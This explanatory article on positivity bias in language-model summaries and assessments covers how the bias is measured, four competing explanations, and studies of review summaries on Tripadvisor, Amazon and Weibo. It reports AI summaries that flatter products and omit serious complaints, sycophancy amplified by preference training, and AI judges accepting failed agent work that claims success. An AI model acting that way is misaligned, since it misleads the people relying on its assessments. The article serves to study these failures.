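# Positivity bias in AI-generated assessments and summaries

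## What positivity bias is and how it is measured

Positivity bias is a systematic tendency to describe, score or forecast things more favourably than they deserve. Researchers studied it in people long before they studied it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now use these models to summarise customer reviews, mark essays, comment on scientific papers, check code and estimate whether a plan will work. In any of these tasks, an overly favourable model can mislead the people who rely on it.

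AI summaries of hotel reviews provide a clear example. Tripadvisor shows an AI-written summary above the guest reviews of many hotels, and in 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? compared some of these summaries with the reviews. The summary for the Riu Palace Santa Maria, a five-star resort in Cape Verde, described its cleanliness as "spotless" and its restaurants as much admired, but the reviews contained 102 mentions of food poisoning. Of the 32 one- and two-star reviews posted between December 2025 and April 2026, 14 reported that someone in the party had fallen seriously ill. Google's AI overview of the same hotel did include a warning about illness.

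Tripadvisor told Which? that it fundamentally disagreed with the investigation's premise. It also explained that its system looks for the themes reviewers mention most often, whatever their star rating, and that a serious but rare complaint may not count as a theme. This is a more interesting defence than it looks. If most guests enjoyed their stay, a summary built this way could match the average tone of the reviews quite well and still omit the one thing a traveller would most want to know. Whether it is biased depends on what one compares it with. (Which? also picked its hotels, so its examples establish that the failure happens and leave open how often.)

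### A signed error

Researchers measure positivity bias by comparing a model's assessments with a reference value for each item. They subtract the reference value from the model's assessment and average the differences across items. If the average is reliably above zero, the model has a positivity bias relative to those reference values. A single generous grade isn't enough to show bias, because the error has to recur.

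Common measures of accuracy discard the sign of an error, so they can't show positivity bias on their own. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), a test of optimism in AI forecasts, gives the example of calibration error. This is the gap between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A model with a calibration error of 5 could be too hopeful throughout, too gloomy throughout, or neither.

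Some researchers, such as Huber and Niklaus (2025) in *CLEAR*, use the term more loosely to mean that text from language models tends to have a more positive tone than text by people. This definition doesn't require any particular text to be wrong, since a cheerful description of a good hotel is accurate. The tendency also doesn't hold everywhere. When Huber and Niklaus had several models improve argumentative texts, the English texts became more negative than the originals, and a set of short German texts became more positive.

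Even a signed average can hide the fact that a model overrates some work and underrates other work. Suppose three essays deserve 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and a model gives them 5, 6 and 7. The errors are +3, +1 and −1, so the model scores one point too high on average, even though it underrates the best essay. The middle score has risen from 5 to 6, and the range has shrunk from six points to two. This narrowing of the range is called rating compression. The model's score rises by only a third of a point for each extra point an essay deserves, so it overrates any essay worth less than 6.5 and underrates any essay worth more.

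The measured bias then depends on which essays are tested. The same model would appear harsh if every essay deserved an 8 or 9, and far too generous if every essay deserved a 2 or 3. Because it puts the three essays in the right order, a study that checked only its ranking would detect no error.

### Four yardsticks

The obvious way to measure positivity bias in a summary is to compare its tone with that of the source text. Quan and Shen (2026) did this in *Soft Deception by Design* for 905 hotels on Tripadvisor, using VADER, a program that scores the tone of a text from −1 to +1. The AI summaries averaged 0.94 and the guest reviews 0.71, a gap of 0.23. The summaries' scores also varied less from hotel to hotel than the reviews' scores did.

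Tone scores are crude, though. VADER adds up the emotional charge of the words and scales the total to a fixed range, so a summary that lists a dozen mild compliments can score near the top even if no guest was ecstatic. Part of the gap may come from how summaries are written.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had a language model label each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86% of cases. This figure counts changes in every direction, so it does not measure positivity bias specifically. Among the Amazon product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, and the paper's printed example, a review by a disappointed tablet buyer, went from neutral to negative. Shifts toward the positive do occur and can matter. UC San Diego's *How Much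 Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 84% of people who read AI summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the original reviews. The researchers had chosen examples with extreme changes of framing.

Peer reviewers of the study, submitted as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, raised two problems that apply to the measure in general. First, many texts mix praise and complaint, which a single label cannot show. Second, a summary has to select what to include. Alessa and colleagues had argued that every part of a news interview is equally relevant, but the area chair (the senior reviewer who weighs the others' reports) replied that there would then be no point in summarising.

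The source may also be untrustworthy. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries overrepresent fake reviews, because fake reviews resemble one another and so produce more of the common themes that a summariser extracts. A summary could match the tone of the reviews and still be wrong about the product.

An essay or a scientific paper has no source text to match, so researchers usually compare the model's rating with those of human experts. Experts disagree, sometimes widely. Reviewers gave the same study of summaries overall scores between 2 and 4, on a scale where 4 means acceptance at the main conference and 3 means acceptance in a companion volume. The area chair gave it 3. An AI reviewer that gave it a 4 would have been anywhere from exactly right to two points too generous, depending on which human score was used for comparison. Averaging many experts' ratings removes individual quirks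 but leaves any bias the whole group shares, as may happen when reviewers for a conference with few places are all harsh or teachers who dislike failing students are all lenient. A gap between the model's ratings and the experts' therefore shows only that they disagree. Working out which is wrong takes further evidence, such as a second marking under stricter conditions.

Other work has a known right answer, such as code that either passes its tests or fails them. On such work, an AI judge, meaning a language model that scores, grades or accepts work, can be measured by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of good work that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of bad work that it rejects. Suppose a judge checks 100 pieces of code, 80 of which work, and accepts 78 of the working pieces and 12 of the 20 broken ones. Its true positive rate is 97.5%, but its true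 negative rate is only 40%. It is right 86% of the time overall, while a judge that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time.

A lenient judge has a high true positive rate and a low true negative rate. A judge that tossed a coin would score about 50% on both, which would show an inability to tell good work from bad rather than leniency. Both rates also depend on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 5, the essay marker described earlier passes both good essays and the bad one. With a pass mark of 8, it fails all three, including the essay that deserved to pass.

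Even with known right answers, a test can't measure leniency if its format leaves no room for it. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and rewrote the incorrect ones to exploit the judges' weaknesses. This method can uncover many biases, such as a preference for novelty, but the judge must choose exactly one answer from each pair, so it can't rate both too generously. The larger limit is that right answers exist mostly for narrow tasks, and even there a set of software tests can miss a bug and pass bad code.

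Some forecasts have no right answer to check at all, because the situation is invented. Cho and Koshiyama get round this by checking a model's internal consistency. They ask the model for the chance that a plan succeeds and, separately, for the chance that it fails. The two should sum to 100. Their score, which they call Skew, compares the success estimate with the one that the failure estimate implies:

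Skew = success − (100 − failure)

A model that answers 70 for success and 45 for failure scores 70 − (100 − 45) = +15. Cho and Koshiyama interpret scores above zero as optimistic.

Skew can be calculated without knowing the true odds, but it can miss optimism when a model's estimates are consistent. A model that gives every hopeless scheme a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure has a Skew of zero. The formula also treats success and failure in the same way, since it rearranges to success + failure − 100. A model that answers 45 for success and 70 for failure scores +15, although it expects the plan to fail. A positive score therefore means that the two estimates add up to more than 100%, not necessarily that the model is optimistic. The example in Cho and Koshiyama's abstract, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15, which is pessimistic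 on their scale.

To separate these cases, they also check whether a model's average estimates for success and for failure are above or below 50. They count the result as classical optimism only when the average for success is above 50 and the average for failure is below it. This helps, provided the true odds in the scenarios are balanced around 50.

### Biases that look similar

Sycophancy is telling users what they seem to want to hear. It depends on the user's view, whereas positivity bias can appear when nobody has expressed one. To tell them apart, a researcher can vary only the user's apparent stake. Cho and Koshiyama tried a mild version of this by making the person facing the decision a stranger, the user or the user's friend. This made a difference of less than 2 points in the two models they tested. Flattery probably explains little of the positivity bias in those forecasts, although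 a scenario about "you" puts far less pressure on a model than a user who says she is quitting her job to open a bakery.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or output like it, above equally good work by others. A model that overrates all work equally has a positivity bias without self-preference. Self-preference can also occur when the average error is negative, as when a model scores its own work accurately and everyone else's too low.

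Overconfidence concerns how certain an assessor is, whether the assessment is favorable or unfavorable. Someone who gives a new restaurant a 95% chance of closing within five years, when 60% of such restaurants do, is both overconfident and pessimistic.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. A base model can continue a film review in the reviewer's style, whether harsh or gushing, but it has no consistent style of its own. If a user types in a question, it may continue with three more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They usually begin by training it on example conversations in which the assistant replies the way they want, which teaches it to answer questions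 and follow instructions.

In the next stage, preference training, the model produces several answers to the same request, and human raters, or other AI models following written guidelines, choose the one they prefer. Developers often use these choices to train a separate reward model that predicts which answers raters would prefer, then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. Many developers also train on tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems and code. Positivity bias could enter at several points in training. The original text may contain it, the example conversations may have an encouraging tone, and raters may prefer pleasant answers to blunt ones even when the blunt ones are right.

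### The human background

In 1969 the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, named after the cheerful heroine of a children's novel. It holds that people everywhere use positive words more often, in more varied ways and more easily than negative ones. Peter Dodds and colleagues tested a version of this on a large scale in 2015. They had native speakers rate the most common words of ten languages for happiness, and in every language the ratings leaned to the positive side of neutral. A program that learned to imitate human text would be expected to pick up this tendency, but that alone would not make it more positive than the people it learned from.

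Optimism bias concerns expectations more than words. In a 1980 study, Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their own chances of various life events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their peers to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Weinstein could detect the bias without knowing what would happen to any of them, because the students' chances cannot, on average, be better than the class average. This is also a consistency check, similar to asking a model separately for the chances of success and failure.

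Psychologists' tests of this kind transfer to machines fairly easily. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including optimism bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. They had expected this because models learn from text that people wrote and then from feedback that people gave, and either could introduce human biases.

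## Four explanations of why AI assessments come out favourable

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for positivity bias in language models. The bias could come from preference training, which rewards answers that people like, or from the human writing that models learn from. It could also arise because models are poor at finding faults and give a safe score when unsure. Sceptics think the favourable assessments reflect the tendencies of particular models on particular tasks, not a general bias. These explanations lead to different predictions, although more than one can be true.

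### Preference training rewards pleasant answers

If raters slightly prefer encouraging answers, the reward model can pass that preference on to the assistant, even if every rater means to reward accuracy. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, argue that preference training leaves models "optimized not for truthfulness or diversity, but for likability and comfort". They had language models chat in groups while playing people with different jobs, and the models' messages were more cheerful than those in human chats. They also found that, in two collections of rated answers, the preferred answers had a more positive tone. They describe this evidence as correlational.

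Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training could turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. In their idealised version of preference training, the assistant's chance of giving an answer is proportional to

(the base model's chance of giving it) × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a base model admires a weak business plan in half of its answers, and the reward model gives every admiring answer one point more than every critical one. With β at 1, training raises the share of admiring answers from 50% to 73%. But if only 1% of the base model's answers were admiring, the same training would raise the share to less than 3%. Training changes behaviour most when the base model could go either way.

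The paper is about sycophancy, but the formula applies to any behaviour, including unearned praise. It also implies that the training step only amplifies what the reward model favours, so the bias must come from the reward model. Shapira and colleagues trace it back to the raters' choices.

It is less clear that raters favour positivity strongly enough to explain why AI assessments come out favourable. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers raters chose differed little in tone from those they rejected. This is compatible with Bian and colleagues' finding, because a difference in a very large dataset can be reliable but too small to predict individual choices.

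A small difference could matter if reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, exaggerate it. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), these models rely on surface features, such as an answer's length, more than people do. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), reward models scored every word in their vocabulary as a reply to the same question. The scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. An assistant trained on such scores might get clearer guidance on how to praise than on how to criticise.

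If preference training is the cause, assistants should give more favourable assessments than their base models. The difference should appear across many tasks, since raters compare answers to all kinds of requests. It should shrink if developers reward accuracy instead of raters' preferences.

A drop would be harder to interpret. Cho and Koshiyama found that post-training made forecasts more optimistic in some model families and less so in others. They suggest that some developers reward helpfulness more, while others emphasise truthfulness. If so, training could shift the bias in either direction, depending on what the developer rewards.

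### Human writing is mostly positive

The simplest version of this explanation is that AI models would pick up the human preference for positive words, described by the Pollyanna hypothesis, through imitation. Dodds, Clark and Desu (2014) found in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* that this pattern barely depends on a word's frequency, so a model would encounter it in rare words as well as common ones.

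A stronger version is that people record successes more often than failures. Scientists publish experiments that worked far more often than experiments that failed. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison from psychology in which the share of positive findings was less than half the usual figure among studies that journals had agreed to publish whatever the result. A model that learns about science from journals could therefore learn that most experiments succeed. Human scientists read the same journals, but as Lee points out, they also spend years watching their own experiments fail. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) calls the published record "a corpus that under-teaches falsification". Business writing has similar gaps, since companies publicise product launches more than cancellations.

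Models seem to pick up this kind of selective reporting in other areas. When Bian and colleagues asked models to invent characters, the models produced far too many professionals and far too few farm workers, the same imbalance found in books.

A model might assess work more positively than human experts do because its training text contains far more papers in which authors present their own work at its best than confidential reports in which reviewers criticise it. So when asked for a review, the model may write more like an author than a reviewer.

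This explanation predicts that base models already have the bias. Marks and Vollberg (2026) report an early sign of a similar bias in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose various sums of money. Most rated gains more intensely than equal losses, as did the one base model they tested, though they call that result preliminary. People given the same task rate gains and losses about equally, so the models weren't simply reproducing how people respond.

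The bias should also be stronger where the writing is more one-sided. Lee proposes giving models the details of completed clinical trials, without the results, and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. Overestimates would show optimism but not its source. Lee also proposes testing whether models make larger errors in medical fields where more failures go unpublished. This would be more informative, because preference training gives no obvious reason to expect that pattern. Lee has not run either test. Cho and Koshiyama looked for a similar pattern across languages and found that models were not more optimistic in languages whose writing is more positive. That counts against the simple version of the explanation, but it doesn't test the effect of unpublished failures in science.

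### Models miss faults and play safe

A careless judge can be lenient even if it has no preference for praise, because every fault it misses makes its assessment more favourable. Finding a fault usually takes more work than missing one. A judge can approve a proof if it finds nothing wrong, but it has to find the line that fails to reject the proof for a good reason.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) describe an "agreeableness bias", in which AI judges reliably confirm good work but often fail to reject bad work. *OSReward* (2026) suggests how this happens when judges check whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they often accepted failed attempts that ended with a claim of success.

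A second habit is choosing a score near the middle of the scale when unsure. A marker who can't tell whether an essay deserves 3 or 9 can give it a 6 and be at most three points out. Psychologists call this central tendency. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) studies it in clinical scoring, where a patient at the extreme of the scale may be the one who most needs attention. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, see similar hedging in peer reviews written with AI help, along with leniency towards weaker papers.

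However, giving a safe score when unsure makes the average too high only if that score is higher than typical work deserves. If typical essays deserve a 6 and an unsure marker gives every essay a 6, the errors cancel out. Weak fault-finding doesn't explain why the safe score would be too high. Perhaps raters dislike low scores, or human markers rarely give them and models learn to do the same.

The explanation predicts that models will overrate bad work, rate excellent work accurately or too low, and become less lenient as they get better at the task. Evidence that models consistently overrate good work, or stay lenient even when they are good at finding faults, would count against it.

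The evidence on skill is mixed. *OSReward* found that even the strongest judges leaned towards acceptance, though less than weaker ones. Jain and colleagues found that models better at producing answers are not reliably better at rejecting wrong ones. Their result is weaker evidence against the skill explanation than it may seem, because writing a good answer and finding a mistake in someone else's are different skills.

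Tests for leniency to bad work can also find leniency that isn't there. If researchers select the essays that a human marker scored lowest, some will be bad, but others will have had an unusually harsh marker, so even a perfectly fair second marker would score the group higher on average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) avoids this by using one human's scores to group the essays and another's to measure the AI's error. With this check, models overrated weak essays relative to strong ones on some sets of essays, but on one set the pattern was absent and on another it reversed.

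### There is no general bias

Sunkavalli mainly argues that an AI judge should be treated like any other rater. Examination boards have long known that two markers can agree about which essays are better while one gives much lower marks. They measure each marker and adjust the marks, rather than looking for a general theory of why markers are lenient. Sunkavalli found that AI judges followed the human ranking about equally well but differed greatly in harshness, and most were harsher than the human markers. New versions of a model could be harsher or more lenient than the old ones.

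Other studies reach different results on tasks that seem similar. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), which also concerns the marking of written answers, found that the language model was more lenient than the human raters. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models often reject correct code, and do so more often when the prompt also asks them to explain the problem and fix it. This may be because asking for a fix suggests that the code is faulty.

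How a question is asked can change the assessment even when the model and the facts stay the same. In Marks and Vollberg's experiments, the stronger response to gains largely disappeared when models rated several sums together or chose between gambles. Cho and Koshiyama found that a model could give more weight to opportunities than to risks in a scenario and still make cautious recommendations.

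Sceptics would expect roughly as many harsh results as lenient ones, and they would expect a model's bias on one task to be a poor guide to its bias on another. A few harsh models aren't enough to make their case, because a general positivity bias could have many exceptions. Both sides could cite *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), in which most of the judges were more lenient than the human experts and one was slightly stricter. A consistent lean towards leniency across a wide range of models and tasks would count against the sceptics, provided researchers had not chosen those models and tasks because they expected to find it.

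### Which explanations can be true together

The predictions differ most clearly on three comparisons:

| Explanation | Assistant compared with its base model | Work that is already good | Models better at finding faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | More favourable | Overrated | Still favourable |
| Human writing | Similar | Overrated | Still favourable |
| Weak fault-finding | Depends on which finds more faults | Accurate or underrated | Less favourable |
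| No general bias | No consistent difference | No consistent error | No consistent change |

Preference training and human writing could both contribute to the bias. A base model could learn a mild bias from text, and preference training could then strengthen it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found this pattern for a related behaviour. The components that carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer already exist in the base model, and post-training strengthens them while leaving those that retrieve the correct answer almost unchanged. The same may not hold for praise when the user has stated no opinion.

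The two causes can also be hard to separate, because developers often build the reward model from a base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built from two families of base model, Llama and Gemma. The two groups differed in how highly they scored words about achievement and words about relationships. This difference came from the base models, though training on more preference data reduced it. A reward model could therefore favour positive answers partly because of the human writing its base model was trained on, and an assistant might then pick up that bias during preference training.

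Preference training can have a larger effect on a model that is weak at finding faults. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, training has little effect on a model that already assigns a high probability to one answer. If a model can reliably detect that a business plan will fail, training should therefore change its assessment little. If it can't, training may shift the assessment towards whichever answer raters like. If both explanations are right, the bias should be largest on work that is hard to judge, and preference training should increase it most there.

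The sceptics' view is harder to combine with the others, but it doesn't rule out training as a cause. If one developer's training makes models more positive and another's makes them harsher, there may be no general bias even though every model's bias comes from its training.

### What evidence can decide

Researchers can find out whether a lenient judge misses faults or notices them and accepts the work anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates a judge's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell good work from bad, from its threshold for accepting work. In the simplest version,

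sensitivity = z(true positive rate) + z(true negative rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. The code judge in the earlier example accepted 97.5% of working code and rejected 40% of broken code, so its sensitivity is 1.96 − 0.25 = 1.71. With a neutral threshold, the same judge would get about 80% of each kind right. Its main problem is leniency. A judge that accepted 90% of working code and 90% of broken code would have a sensitivity of zero, and a stricter threshold would only make it reject more of both.

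A lenient threshold fits preference training or human writing better, and low sensitivity fits weak fault-finding. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models can be equally good at telling right from wrong but have very different thresholds, and so need different remedies.

Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information, though. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. The models answered poorly, but simple classifiers trained on their internal activity could tell the texts apart. Post-training made these answers worse on average, but it corrected the poor answers that several base models gave when judging whether negated statements were true. Post-training can therefore change how well a model uses what it has learned, as well as how lenient it is. Laubrock didn't test judgments of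 quality, but the same method could show whether a lenient judge internally represents a fault that it doesn't report.

Comparing base models with assistants can test whether the bias comes from human writing, but it can't show that preference training caused a difference between them. Laubrock had versions of two models from each stage of post-training, and in both, the change in authorship judgments came before preference training, during training on example conversations. To identify the cause, researchers need to test the model after every stage or train copies that differ only in what the raters reward.

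Settling the dispute with the sceptics requires a broader comparison, in which the same models assess work of known quality on many tasks, with several wordings of each request. If models that are lenient about essays are also lenient about code and forecasts, there is a shared tendency that needs explaining. If their rankings change from task to task, and some assessments are too favourable while others are too harsh, the sceptics are right, and users will have to test each model on the task they want it to do.

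## Whether summaries are more positive than their sources

Summaries are a good place to start testing the four explanations because researchers can compare each summary with its source. The results depend on what the model is summarising. When it summarises a single product review, it errs in both directions, most often by making a positive review sound neutral. AI summaries that combine many people's posts or reviews score as more positive than the originals on the two platforms discussed below. Summaries of research make findings sound broader than they are, whether the news is good or bad.

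### How often the tone changes

The best-known measurements come from Alessa and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, who produced the 21.86% figure mentioned earlier. They had four language models summarise each of 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the sources and summaries as positive, neutral or negative.

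On the reviews, Llama 3 8B changed the tone in 14.5% of cases, Llama 3.2 3B in 14.9%, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 16.0% and Phi-3 Mini in 34.5%. The rates were closer together on the interviews, ranging from 21.9% to 26.2%.

The version of the paper that Alessa and colleagues published in December 2025 gives a higher average, 26.42%, because it includes two more models. They added one Qwen model and one Gemma model after a peer reviewer asked why the study had left those out. Qwen3 4B changed the tone of 27.8% of reviews and 45.9% of interviews, and Gemma 3 27B changed 26.5% and 41.9%. The earlier results for the original four models still stand, with an average of 21.86% across reviews and interviews. UC San Diego rounds the new average to 26.5% and describes it as the share of reviews whose sentiment changed, but it also includes interviews. The average for reviews alone is about 22%.

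Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini on 500 Amazon reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would contain a mistake even if every summary were faithful. That is roughly the rate of change measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Llama models on reviews. Labelling errors probably produce fewer false changes than this, because GPT-4o-mini may well mislabel a confusing review and its summary in the same way, and because customers' star ratings don't always match what they write.

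The choice of reviews may also have raised the rates. The July 2025 version calls the reviews a random sample, but Alessa and colleagues told the peer reviewers that they had picked the 1,000 longest reviews within a length limit. Long reviews have more room for both praise and complaint, so a single label for them is less stable.

One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they couldn't say whether people would do better or worse. They replied that nobody could employ people to summarise at this scale, so the relevant question is whether the AI's errors are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a company deciding whether to use the technology, but it doesn't show whether the models are more positive than human summarisers would be.

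### Which way the tone moves

The July 2025 version also breaks the changes down by direction for the original four models. Adding up the changes in each direction gives a signed result:

| Model | Reviews made more favourable | Reviews made less favourable | Interviews made more favourable | Interviews made less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
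| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

On the reviews, three of the models made nearly as many favourable errors as unfavourable ones, while Phi-3 Mini's errors were mostly unfavourable. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened to 21.2% of reviews with Phi-3 Mini and 6.2% to 7.4% with the others. On the interviews, all four models erred slightly towards the favourable, mainly because they made negative interviews neutral. Complete reversals were rare, with 1.4% to 2.2% of reviews and at most 0.7% of interviews going from negative to positive.

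For every model, most of the changes to reviews (between 66% and 81%) ended at neutral, which looks more like caution than a bias toward praise. But the models could still be softening criticism more than these totals suggest, because the percentages are shares of all reviews. For example, if 80 of 100 reviews are positive and 10 are negative, a model that turns 7 of the positive ones and 4 of the negative ones neutral has made more reviews less favourable than more favourable. Yet it has toned down 40% of the negative reviews and only 9% of the positive ones, so a shopper looking for warnings could miss many of them.

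The order of the source text can also make a summary more favourable. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries resembled the first third of the source more closely than the middle or the end. If a review opens with praise and closes with complaints, a summary that concentrates on the opening will make the product sound better than the review does, even if the model isn't biased towards praise. By their measure, 5.94% of summaries clearly favoured the beginning over the middle in the first version of the study, and 10.12% did after they added two newer models.

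### What the 32% figure measures

In the UC San Diego experiment described earlier, 84% of participants were willing to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review, compared with 52% after reading the review itself. The university's headline figure of 32% is the difference between these shares in percentage points. The 70 participants judged products such as headsets, headlamps and radios.

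People who read a chatbot's summary of a product review were 32 percentage points more likely to want the product than people who read the original review, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. That is a relative increase of about 62%. In ScienceBlog's example, the summary of a headlamp review called the headlamp bright and versatile but left out the stiff headband, the awkward charging port and the two stars the reviewer had taken off.

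The phrase "32% more likely" understates the effect in the experiment but greatly overstates the effect of typical summaries. Alessa and colleagues told the peer reviewers that the experiment used only summaries that turned a neutral or negative review positive. In their breakdown, this happened to 3.7% to 4.0% of reviews, depending on the model. If each of these summaries raised the share of willing buyers by 32 percentage points and all other summaries had no effect, the average rise across all reviews would be about 1.3 points.

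That is only a rough estimate, because the other summaries could have effects too. A summary that drops the complaints from a positive review might win over more buyers, and one that turns a positive review neutral might put buyers off. The experiment tested neither case. Alessa and colleagues acknowledged in their reply that they don't know how often such changes in behaviour would happen.

The summaries were more favourable than the reviews, but they were also shorter and tidier, which alone could make a product more appealing. A third group reading accurate summaries would have separated the two effects. In a further test, people offered to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the favourable summary, a modest change compared with the jump in willingness to buy. The experiment is good evidence that a misleadingly favourable summary can change what people say they would do, but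 it doesn't measure how much AI summaries change sales.

### Attempts to correct the summaries

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing the errors, three for a separate test of fact-checking and 15 for summaries. Some were instructions for the model to preserve the original sentiment, or to criticise and rewrite its own draft. Others split or rearranged the text so that the model would draw on more than the opening. A final group adjusted the probabilities of particular words as the model wrote.

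The same method could help one model and harm another. Telling the model to be an unbiased summariser cut Phi-3 Mini's rate of changes on reviews from 34.5% to 25.5%, but raised Llama 3.2 3B's from 14.9% to 24.0%. All 15 methods lowered the rate on reviews for Phi-3 Mini and raised it for Llama 3.2 3B. Only three lowered it for Llama 3 8B, each by less than one percentage point.

That best method made the model less likely to use negative words, which would normally be expected to worsen a positivity bias. It may have made summaries of reviews more faithful because the models' most common error there was to make positive reviews less positive. On interviews, where Llama 3 8B already leaned slightly towards the favourable, the same method increased the changes from 21.9% to 24.9%. Developers who want to reduce positivity bias therefore need to track the direction of the errors, or they may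 choose a correction that makes the bias worse.

### Summaries of many people's posts

Summaries on shopping and travel sites usually combine many reviews. The system may have to choose which reviews to use before writing the summary, and both steps can introduce bias. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, measured the two steps separately on Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform that shows AI summaries of the discussion around trending hashtags.

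Weibo lists the posts that each summary draws on. Liu and Zhang collected the summaries for 2,421 hashtags from November 2024, the 22,172 posts behind them and all 644,485 posts they could find under the same hashtags. They scored the tone of each text with a language model trained for the purpose, on a scale from about −2 to 2. The average was 0.39 for all posts, 0.45 for the selected posts and 1.04 for the summaries. The choice of posts accounts for 0.06 of the 0.65-point gap between all posts and the summaries, and the writing of the summaries accounts for the other 0.59, or about nine-tenths.

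The evidence for bias in the choice of posts is weaker than Liu and Zhang suggest. They found a statistically significant difference between the selected posts and the full set for 1,939 of the hashtags. But each summary drew on only about nine posts, out of roughly 270. The typical score of nine randomly chosen posts would often differ noticeably from that of the full set, so many hashtags would fail this test even if the selection were unbiased. The average difference of 0.06 is better evidence that the selection favours positive posts, but it is small.

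The larger gap, between the selected posts and the summary, is harder to dismiss, although part of it may come from the scoring. Many posts express little emotion, which pulls their average towards zero. A summary combines opinions from several posts, so it could score higher even if it represented each opinion fairly. The VADER scores for hotels have a similar problem.

Liu and Zhang also noticed that Weibo tended to select posts from verified institutions and users with many followers, who may be more upbeat than ordinary users. They add that the Chinese government has long encouraged "positive energy" online, which may have influenced how Weibo designed and trained its system. If so, the result may be due more to Weibo's choices than to language models in general. Companies elsewhere make similar choices. Lee, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, contrasts shopping platforms whose summaries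 include both good and bad points with those that include only the good. Even a model with no positivity bias could produce a positive-only summary on a platform of the second kind.

Tripadvisor's hotel summaries follow a similar pattern to Weibo's. Quan and Shen found that the summaries were more positive than the reviews by about 0.2 for good hotels and by as much as 0.45 for poor ones. The gap was also larger for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suggest that a model given little information defaults to the cheerful language it learned in training.

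A simpler explanation for the difference between good and poor hotels is that VADER scores can't go above 1. If a good hotel's reviews already score 0.8, its summary can score at most 0.2 higher. A system that wrote an equally glowing summary of every hotel would therefore produce the same pattern, and its summaries wouldn't help a traveller tell a good hotel from a bad one.

### Whether positive summaries change later posts

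Liu and Zhang also tested whether Weibo's summaries changed the mood of the discussion that followed. At the time, Weibo had summaries for some trending hashtags but not others. This allowed them to use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over the same period:

effect = (change in tone with a summary) − (change in tone without one)

The method allows for some topics being more cheerful than others from the start. It assumes that the tone of the two groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had received summaries. Liu and Zhang checked that the groups' tone had followed similar trends beforehand, then compared posts from before and after each hashtag last appeared on Weibo's list of trending topics. They analysed positive and negative summaries separately because their effects might otherwise cancel out.

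Neither positive nor negative summaries had a detectable effect on the tone of later posts. The estimated effect of positive summaries was −0.041 points on the four-point scale, with a standard error of 0.041. The range is roughly −0.12 to +0.04, so a rise of more than 0.04 points is unlikely. The estimate for negative summaries was 0.013, with a slightly wider range. Liu and Zhang found similar results when they matched hashtags by length, type, popularity and time on the list, and when they removed hashtags that had trended more than once.

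These estimates cover everyone who posted, many of whom may never have seen a summary. Users had to open the hashtag, scroll down to a folded box and click on it to read the full text. If few people did so, a strong effect on those readers might not show up in the average. In the San Diego experiment, by contrast, every participant in the summary group received a summary to read and had little other information. The two results are therefore compatible. By May 2025 Weibo had made its summaries more prominent, so a repeat of the study could get a different result.

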